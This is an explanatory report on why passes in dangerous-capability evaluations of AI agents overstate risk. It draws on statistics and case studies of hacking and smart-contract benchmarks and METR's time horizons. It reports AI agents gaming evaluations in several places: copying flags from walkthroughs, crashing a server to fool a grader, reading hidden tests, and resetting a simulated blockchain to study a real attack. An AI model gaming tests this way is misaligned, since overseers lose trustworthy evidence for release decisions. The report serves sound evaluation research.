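# Why a successful dangerous-capability demonstration is not a clean lower bound on risk

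## Why a success is read as a lower bound, and what that assumes

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to serious harm, usually hacking, helping with biological weapons or manipulating people. AI companies, government institutes and other outside evaluators run these tests before a model is released, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and with what safeguards. To avoid staging real attacks, evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe or simplified substitutes for the harmful ones. In a typical hacking test, the model must find a flaw in the software of a practice computer system, write an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw) and retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves it got in.

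Many of these tests involve agents, which are AI models that work in steps and use tools, for example to run code or search the web. An agent's transcript is the full record of what it read, wrote and did during a test. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt counts as a success. Readers of the published results mostly see a summary of those decisions. The summary may be the share of tasks passed, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It may also be a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which evaluators estimate that the model succeeds half the time.

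People tend to conclude little from a failed test, because the model might have passed with better instructions or tools. They conclude more from a pass, because it seems to show that the model can do the task. On this view, a pass gives a lower bound on capability, meaning that the model is at least as capable as the result shows. People can then easily treat the pass as a lower bound on danger too.

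### Why failures count for less

There is good evidence for distrusting failures. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had a 5% success rate at exploiting one common kind of memory flaw on the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that provides tools, prompts and feedback. The model's success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so the first test had missed an ability the model already had.

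Even a long run of failures under one set-up does not rule out occasional success. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes what models can solve, zero successes in 128 attempts puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate at about 3/128, or 2.3%. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculated how many trials a claim of absence needs and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few to support the policy claims attached to them. Models may also fail because they refuse a task they could do or underperform on purpose.

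Barnett and Thiergart (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, give the strongest statement of the other half of the asymmetry. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they write that when a system completes a task, "this conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities." On this view, the demonstrated capabilities form a lower bound, and safety measures must guard against at least that much. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "by now a commonplace" that tests bound capability only from below.

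Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, an evaluator can expect about 60% on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. They warn that a model might perform much better in real conditions than it did in the test. Their caveat applies equally in the other direction, since a skill that works on a practice system may fail on a real one.

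The phrase "successfully completes" is also ambiguous. If it means that the system really did the task, the claim is close to true by definition. But an evaluator starts with only a recorded success, which is a grader's decision about an attempt, and still has to find out whether the system did the task.

Ordinary testing practice gives failures more scrutiny than successes. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published guidelines for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. If a run fails for a "spurious" reason, such as a crash or a refusal that a little extra training would remove, evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. METR recognises that successes can be spurious too, for example when a bug gives a wrong solution a high score, but it sets a stricter condition for correcting them. Evaluators should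 alter and rerun a task only if the code has a clear bug, or if a new trial with humans shows the task to be significantly easier than they had thought. They must also read every run that fell short of the best score and explain why. The guidelines list warning signs of overestimation, such as occasional success on very hard tasks, but they don't require evaluators to read every run that got full marks.

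METR has a good reason for this, since a company that wants a low danger score has a motive to dismiss its model's successes. But if evaluators recheck failures but few successes, the remaining errors will tend to be runs wrongly counted as successes.

### What lies between a pass and a danger

Getting from a grader's decision to a claim about danger takes three inferences: from a recorded success to skill at the test, from that skill to ability at the real task, and from that ability to added harm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain using two terms from measurement theory. A test has internal validity if its scores reflect the skill it is supposed to measure, and external validity if that skill carries over to conditions outside the test. The paper's chain ends in safe deployment rather than harm,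 so this report covers the step from ability to harm separately below.

False passes, which are attempts scored as successes although the agent did not show the tested skill, undermine a test's internal validity by inflating its score. One source is contamination, where the model gets the answer from its training data or looks it up during the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online write-ups. Another source is cheating, which here means passing by a route the task forbids or was not meant to allow, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. Agents have rewritten evaluation code to report success, exploited bugs in scoring functions, and "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the scripts as instructed.

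The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to tell tests apart from real use. It concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. That is a reasonable concern about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a model that exploits a loophole can also pass a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure.

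Defenders of the lower-bound reading can reasonably reply that an agent that succeeds through an unforeseen shortcut has still shown some capability, perhaps a worrying one. Kirgis and colleagues grant this, and that the capability may be important, but deny that it is the skill the test's designers wanted to measure. They seem right, which means that a success is always a lower bound on some capability, but no one can tell which one from the score alone.

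Mahran's theory includes an "echo test", in which an evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. Under his assumptions, a system that passes on every input can tell apart everything the evaluator can, so passing sets a lower bound on that ability. But a program that only copies its input also passes, and Mahran states explicitly that its pass certifies nothing about competence.

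Luck complicates matters even when the grader is right. According to the philosophical account given in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success does not show reliability. If a model succeeds once in 128 attempts, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is about 0.04%. Other researchers set the bar far lower. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) a question counts as within a model's reach if the chance p of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

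pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model with p = 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. Which definition suits depends on the threat. Someone who can retry cheaply and unnoticed cares about pass@k, while someone who gets one chance before the defenders react cares about p.

Even if the skill is real, whether it transfers to the harmful task depends on the proxy, and the way proxies are designed works against reading a success as a lower bound. An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators identify a way the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for it, try to get the model to do them, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it can. The paper points out that a failure is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Evaluators therefore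 have reason to make proxies easier than the tasks they stand for. But a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Everyone who can run a marathon can run a mile, so failing to run a mile rules out the marathon, but running one proves very little about whether someone can finish a marathon. A pass would be a lower bound on ability at the dangerous task only if the proxy were at least as hard as that task in every respect that matters, which is nearly the opposite of what a screening test requires.

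Gaps of this kind also appear in ordinary work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study of SWE-Bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. It found that the software's maintainers would not have accepted nearly half of the passing solutions. In Kirgis and colleagues' own study of a simulated airline help desk, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored roughly the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break company policy under pressure from a customer.

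Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues checked that same airline test and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. With those tasks removed, the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A scoring bug in another benchmark had led to a 16% underestimate of one model's performance. Elicitation may leave real abilities hidden, or it may overfit, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is a network of governments.

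The net error can therefore be positive or negative, even on the same test. For example, if a test records 80% of genuine successes and wrongly passes 5% of the attempts that should fail, an agent that can truly do 10% of the tasks will score 12.5%, which is too high. An agent that can truly do half of them will score 42.5%, which is too low. The errors cancel at a true rate of 20%, so the test overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

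### How much a single pass proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the hidden assumption visible. The figures here are an illustration and come from no real test. Let the probability that a model has some dangerous skill be 5% before the test. If it has the skill, it passes 80% of the time. If it lacks the skill, it passes anyway with probability f, the false-pass rate. Then

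P(skill given a pass) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × f)

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 such models, 500 have the skill and 400 of those pass. If f is 5%, 475 of the 9,500 models without the skill also pass, so only 400 of the 875 passing models, or about 46%, have it. If f is 1%, there are only 95 false passes, and the share rises to about 81%. It reaches 100% only if f is zero, so saying that a pass "conclusively establishes" the skill assumes that false passes are impossible.

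Making a test more sensitive helps little. If every model with the skill passed, instead of 80% of them, the probability that a passing model has the skill would rise only from 46% to 51%, at a 5% false-pass rate. Reading the transcripts of the passes and discarding those that don't show the skill would help far more. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect that outside evaluators with more time and fuller information would produce fewer false passes and false failures, partly because they could rerun tests.

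The starting probability matters as well. Someone who thought before the test that the model had a 50% chance of having the skill would put it at 94% after a pass, even with the 5% false-pass rate. A pass that confirms what several other tests have already shown is therefore fairly safe to take at face value. The lower-bound reading is weakest for a pass that makes news because nobody expected it.

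Even a doubtful pass can justify precautions, which don't require proof. A jump from 5% to 46% is a ninefold increase, and 46% is more than enough to justify them if the skill could help someone kill thousands of people. But the word "conclusively" overstates what such a pass shows.

The same assumption appears openly in the formal literature. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of evaluation as the estimation of a lower bound. They order tests by the severity of danger, y, that each can detect, and write M(y) = 1 when a system passes at level y. Their estimate of how dangerous the system is, ŷ, is the highest level at which it passes:

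ŷ = sup(y : M(y) = 1)

The estimate ŷ is the level of the hardest test a system passes. Reading it as a lower bound assumes that the system fails every test above its true level, so ŷ can be too low but never too high. If false passes are possible, a single one above the true level makes ŷ too high, because ŷ depends only on the highest pass. With ten tests above the true level and an independent 5% chance of a false pass on each, ŷ is too high about 40% of the time. At 1% per test, it is still too high about 10% of the time.

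### From ability to harm

Say that the pass is genuine and the skill carries over to the real task. That still leaves open how much harm the AI adds. A simple formula separates the pieces:

added harm = number of attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × damage per success

The difference in brackets is a form of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. If attackers attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each causing $100,000 of damage if it works, and AI raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, the added harm is $1 million a year. If they already reach 3% with existing tools, AI adds no harm, however well the model did on its test.

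A true lower bound on a model's skill does not determine any of the terms that make up risk. The success rate with AI depends on who is using which product against which real target, and the product may refuse to help. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, points out that tests of knowledge alone overstate risk because a model may contain hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it. A test without a comparison group does not measure the success rate without AI, which is why researchers also run studies such as a laboratory trial with novices. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do harm and what stops them, and the damage depends on the target and on how fast its defenders respond.

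The formula simplifies one that risk modellers use. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI. They then used estimates from experts, and from language models simulating experts, of how each factor would change for an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk. The human experts, who worked on only one scenario, disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

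In that fuller model AI can change all four factors, which matters for sceptics as much as for alarmists. Suppose AI makes attacks so cheap that the 1,000 attempts become 10,000, while the success rate stays at 2%. The simple formula gives zero added damage, because nobody has become better at attacking. But yearly damage has risen from $2 million to $20 million, an increase that a test of skill would not measure.

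Murray and colleagues call capability tests an imperfect proxy for risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, partly reflects this distinction between capability and risk. It requires evaluations with both internal and external validity, and treats estimating the probability and severity of harm as a separate task. But when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the code requires it to sort the risk into tiers defined by what the model can do. The company may also include estimates of the risk itself.

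## Hacking challenges and smart contracts: when the answer was already available

In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that some agents had passed hacking tests by looking up the answers online. Others had knocked a server offline when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. The automatic graders scored both as successes.

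Agents passed by cheating in 0.3% of all attempts on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8% of those on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. These rates include failed attempts, but a reader deciding how far to trust a pass needs to know what share of passes came from cheating. If agents passed 20% of their attempts on each test (an invented figure), cheating would account for 1.5% of the passes on Cybench and 24% of those on CVE-Bench.

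### Looking up the flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 professional-level challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve flags. The challenges date from 2022 to 2024. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest. In one challenge, the agent faces a login page that asks for a password and a one-time code. It also gets a copy of the site's source code, which reveals the password and contains a bug that lets an attacker bypass the one-time code. The copy has a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is on the server, so an agent that submits the real flag has presumably broken in.

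Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, an attempt passes if the agent submits the correct string, called a flag, or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands. The grader doesn't check how the agent got the flag. Competitors and organisers often publish walkthroughs after a contest, and some include the flag. CAISI found GPT-5 downloading a walkthrough, searching it for the letters that begin a flag in that competition, and submitting the match. It confirmed three passes of this kind by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's earlier model o3, and none by the other models it checked. In a separate incident that cutting off internet access would not have prevented, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

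According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the old Cybench instructions did not tell agents that looking up flags was against the rules. Passes obtained this way still count as cheating under the definition in CAISI's *Background* to the review, which is based on what the evaluator intended to measure.

Four passes is a small number, but CAISI's agents had to improvise their searches with general coding tools. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave an existing hacking agent a proper web search tool and tested it on NYU CTF Bench, a set of older competition challenges. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and followed a walkthrough in 8. On one challenge it discovered a Python package that contained every flag in the benchmark, installed it and printed the answer.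 Some of the searching was legitimate, so the higher score reflects both copied answers and real research. On another challenge, for example, the agent read general guides to exploitation, then found and used the flaw itself.

Agents can also get a flag without attacking anything or looking anything up. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used AI judges and some human checks to trace how agents had got 1,056 flags in four sets of challenges. The transcript showed a real attack in 72.9% of cases, and in another 10.9% the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that people then verified. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, rising to 31.0% on Cybench. Of these unsupported flags, 17 came from memory or an outside source, while 151 had been exposed by the test environment. These labels are uncertain, because reading an exposed file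 may be the intended solution to an easy challenge, and Milner and colleagues concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell when it is.

In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the server it was supposed to break into. It still passed by taking the flag from the organisers' own walkthrough, which it found on GitHub.

### A crashed server scored as an exploited one

On CVE-Bench, the agent must use a publicly catalogued software flaw (a CVE) to produce a specified effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. The grader checks only for the effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. CAISI found false passes like this from several models, concentrated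 in a few of the 15 tasks. It has since added a rule that agents must exploit the flaw described, and that crashing the server some other way counts as a failure.

Flooding a server with junk until it crashes is an attack, but it takes no understanding of the flaw, so GPT-4o's pass is not evidence that the model could write an exploit for that flaw.

When GPT-4o crashed the server, it did what CAISI calls grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. CAISI classifies the use of walkthroughs as solution contamination, where the agent gets information about the answer that it would not have in the real situation. Evaluators can reduce solution contamination by restricting internet access and removing leaked answers from the test environment. Those steps would not have stopped GPT-4o from crashing the server. To prevent or catch that, evaluators needed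 a sturdier server, a better grader or a check of the transcript.

CAISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its search could miss cases. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI had several AI models look for known tricks in each one and counted cases where their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. This removed false alarms but didn't recover cases the models had missed, so the true rates are more likely to be higher than the reported ones than lower. Subtracting a lower bound on false passes from the total pass rate gives an upper bound on genuine passes. If a model passed 20% of its CVE-Bench attempts, and at least 4.8% of all attempts were passes by cheating, then at most 15.2% were genuine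 passes.

### When the model remembers the answer

Transcript review can catch lookup because lookup leaves a trace, such as a web address or a downloaded page, but memorisation may leave none. A model that saw a walkthrough during training can go straight to the right flaw and exploit it correctly, and its transcript will look like the work of a skilled hacker. Only clumsy cases stand out, such as one Milner and colleagues describe in which DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, so it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway.

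Researchers have tried to catch memorisation in other ways, without much success. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report that their agent scored 95% on a high-school-level benchmark. Suspicious of the result, they asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, so the agent may have solved them on the spot. On another task, the agent used a web address from a different challenge and returned that challenge's flag, which does suggest memorisation.

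Lee and colleagues told agents not to use anything they already knew about a challenge. Successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction might also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge they were allowed to use. Lee and colleagues then entered agents in live competitions, where no solutions were yet public. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, against 14.4% of the old ones. That would be strong evidence of memorisation if the two sets were equally hard, but they admit that they cannot separate the effects of memory and difficulty.

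Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing recent challenges for Cybench. A model's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff, and nearly half the challenges came out after the cutoffs of all but one of the models they tested. This protection wears off as developers train new models, because training data from 2025 could include material about every challenge in the set.

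### Smart contracts attacked after the training cutoff

A better test for memorisation is to compare a model's performance on tasks that appeared before and after its training cutoff. If it does well on the older ones because it remembers the answers, it should do worse on the newer ones.

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues applied this test to smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone can read the code, and no person approves the transactions, so a bug can let a stranger withdraw other people's money. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, came from a project with Anthropic and contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

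For each contract, the evaluators recreate the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment on an isolated machine, so any theft is simulated. The agent gets the contract's source code, an hour, and a million units of the blockchain's currency. It has to find a flaw and write a program that makes money from it. An attempt succeeds if the agent's balance grows by at least 0.1 units, a threshold that excludes trivial gains. A contract counts as exploited if any of eight attempts succeeds, which is pass@k with k = 8.

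Together, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, for $550.1 million in simulated funds. The success rate did not fall after the cutoff. Of the 34 contracts that attackers hit after the cutoff dates, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 had a later cutoff, which left 20 contracts, and it exploited 13 of them, or 65%, for $3.7 million.

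The takings fell by more than 99%, but they are a poor guide to memorisation because they depend mostly on how much money each contract held. Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, made up 92% of the post-cutoff value, and FPC alone accounted for $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million. The success rate is more informative, but 34 contracts are too few to estimate it precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 71%, so the sample could have missed a modest drop.

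The cutoff dates also precede the end of at least two models' training data. Xiao and colleagues used 1 June 2025 for Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for every other model. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Opus 4.5's training data ran to August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5's to July. Anthropic separately gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, which is January 2025 for Sonnet 4.5. The real attack on WebKeyDAO took place in March 2025, between Sonnet 4.5's two dates, so the model probably saw less about it than about older attacks, but it may have seen something.

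Xiao and colleagues recognised that public discussion of attacks might still have contaminated their results, so in October 2025 they also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws and no past attacks to remember. Both agents found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in simulation. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's rewards also credited tokens to whoever called it. Running GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

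Those two flaws are better evidence of skill at new targets than the other 207 successes combined. They also yield a far smaller dollar figure. Xiao and colleagues go too far when they describe the $4.6 million as "a concrete lower bound for the economic harm" that such capabilities could enable. They chose contracts they knew were vulnerable because someone had already robbed them, whereas an attacker has to find the vulnerable ones first. As they acknowledge, this means that an attacker's profit can't be calculated from the benchmark. The benchmark also doesn't show how much harm AI would add, since the original attackers presumably managed without these agents.

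An update strengthens the case that the skill is real. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, again with eight attempts at each. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. A perfect score on 12 contracts implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on similar contracts. The January attacks remain in some doubt because Anthropic's training data for at least one of the models, Opus 4.7, ran into that month, but memory of individual attacks is unlikely to explain a perfect score.

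### What a cutoff split can and cannot rule out

If the date is right, a cutoff split rules out the possibility that the model memorised the particular attack. It can also give a rough idea of how much memorisation inflated the older scores. Let m be the share of older targets whose solution the model remembers, and s its success rate without memory. Then

older score = m + (1 − m) × s

newer score = s

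and therefore

m = (older score − newer score) / (1 − newer score)

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on past smart-contract attacks and compared their scores on attacks from before 2025 with those on attacks from 2025 onwards. Opus 4.7's score for identifying the flaw fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, which gives an m of about 19%. Its score for exploiting the flaw fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%, which gives about 10%. The smaller fall makes sense because agents in the exploitation task already knew the kind of flaw and where it was, so they had less to gain from remembering it.

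The calculation assumes that the two groups are equally hard and that the model has memorised nothing about the newer one. Huang and colleagues describe the 2025 attacks as later than the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested, but Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026. In effect, they compared older, widely discussed attacks with newer ones that had received less attention. The true share of memorised answers could be higher than these estimates if the model had memorised some of the newer attacks, or lower if those attacks were harder.

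*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) solved the date problem by using only attacks that took place after every model in the test had been released. The best agent had scored 61.1% for exploitation on older tasks, but on 22 new incidents, all 110 attempts by five agents failed. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the new tasks were also harder, because agents had to gather information from the blockchain, obtain the right tokens and turn a profit without hints. Opus 4.6 did better at spotting flaws in the new incidents, finding 65% of them against 47.5% in the old tasks. If memorisation had raised the old scores, that figure should have fallen too. Difficulty therefore seems the likelier reason for the failed exploits.

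Even when a test is split at the right date, later targets may resemble earlier ones. Developers copy each other's code and repeat each other's mistakes, and Huang and colleagues warn that overlapping write-ups can contaminate a test indirectly. In Peng and colleagues' new incidents, all or nearly all of the agents spotted six of the flaws, which were fairly simple errors within a single function. None of the agents spotted another four. The hard cases typically depended on how several contracts interacted, or on what one protocol assumed about another. Recognising a familiar mistake in unfamiliar code is a real skill that human auditors also rely on, but a high success rate at it is weak evidence that an agent can find new kinds of mistakes.

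Splitting attacks by whether they happened before or after a model's training cutoff also doesn't detect or prevent lookup, because both kinds are on the public record. Park and Gleason, in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, gave GPT-5.4 20 past attacks that had worked by manipulating prices, and it produced a profitable exploit for 10 of them. They then learned that the agent had been using a blockchain search service to find the real attacker's transaction and model its own attack on it. When they blocked access to later transactions, it succeeded in only 2 cases. In one test with this restriction, the agent reset its copy of the blockchain to a later date, studied the attack, restored the original date and wrote a working exploit.

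### An attacker can look things up too

A good reply to all this is that real attackers can use the internet too. An agent that finds or remembers a public attack and makes it work has done something a criminal would pay for, so an evaluator who discards every such pass may understate the danger. CAISI accepts part of this argument. It says full internet access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the upper limit of a model's abilities on some tasks, and its own hacking tests now let agents install software and visit approved sites.

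How much looking up an answer shows about real attacks depends on what the agent retrieved. A flag, the secret string that proves a break-in, exists only for the test. No website lists such a string for a real bank, so copying a flag corresponds to nothing a real attacker could do. In Lee and colleagues' logs, 63 of the 71 attempts to cheat were of this kind. GPT-5.4 similarly read a transaction made after the moment at which it was supposed to be acting, whereas the first person to carry out an attack has no record of it to study.

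A published account of a flaw can be useful to an attacker because the same flaw may survive in unpatched systems and in contracts that reuse the code. In the FPC case, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, because Opus 4.5 went after many contracts with the same weakness. An agent that remembers an old attack could go after copies of the original target in the same way. That would be a real and harmful ability, even if the agent could never have discovered the flaw itself. It is less clear how much this ability adds to the danger, since a person without AI can read the same account.

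Knowing about an attack is also not enough to carry it out. GPT-5.4 still failed in half of Park and Gleason's cases when it could access the real attacker's transactions. They later blocked that access but gave the agent written guidance they had distilled from the same 20 attacks, and its successes rose from 2 to 14. Public knowledge can evidently make an agent much more dangerous to targets that resemble past ones. Park and Gleason do not know whether the guidance would help against other kinds of targets.

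## GPT-5.6 Sol: one model measured at 11 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could complete on its own. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. CAISI had found successful cheating in at most 4.8% of attempts on its hacking tests, where each false pass adds the same small amount to the score. But a few false passes on long tasks can multiply METR's estimate.

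### How METR turns passes into hours

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task to find out how hard it is. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The model attempts each task six times.

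METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β)

For example, if β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 27% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 12% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

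A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds, on average, on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model itself may take more or less time, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

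These figures matter because a model that could carry out long research projects alone might speed up the development of its own successors with little human involvement. METR has used the time horizon as evidence about that risk, citing a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would be alarming if real.

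### Three scoring rules

In some tasks Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it accessed hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
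| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly. The model might have succeeded without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The estimate may instead be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

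Discarding the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well in them as in the runs where it followed the rules. But an agent probably cheats more when it is stuck, in which case the remaining runs contain too many successes and the estimate is too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

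The last rule measures the ability to get a passing score by any means, which may be worth knowing but isn't the same as the ability to do 270 hours of software work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

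The conclusion is plausible, though neither piece of evidence is an independent test of Sol. OpenAI supplied the scores, and cheating could have inflated those too, but inflated scores that still look ordinary would, if anything, strengthen METR's case. The trend is weaker evidence because it shows what to expect of a typical new model, and it would be least reliable if Sol were exceptional. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

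Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. Its horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report. The choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of about 2.3 and Sol's by more than 23.

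### How a few long tasks move the estimate

To see how this can happen, suppose a suite has 30 tasks, five at each of six lengths, and a model attempts each task once.

| Task length | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 32 hours | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If the seven passes by cheating count as failures, the model passes 15 of the 30 tasks, and its time horizon, where the fitted curve crosses 50%, is 5.7 hours. If they count as successes, it passes 22, and its time horizon is about 320 hours. Counting them as successes therefore raises the pass rate from 50% to 73% but increases the time horizon more than fiftyfold.

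No task in this suite takes close to 320 hours. The figure is so high because the model now appears to do better on 32-hour tasks than on four-hour ones, which makes the fitted curve almost flat. At 32 hours, the model's fitted chance of success is still 64%. The curve reaches 50% only after more than three further doublings of task length, beyond the range of the data.

Discarding the seven runs gives an estimate of 6.8 hours, but it leaves only three attempts at tasks of 16 hours or more. If the one remaining attempt at a 32-hour task had succeeded, the estimate would have nearly doubled to 12.4 hours.

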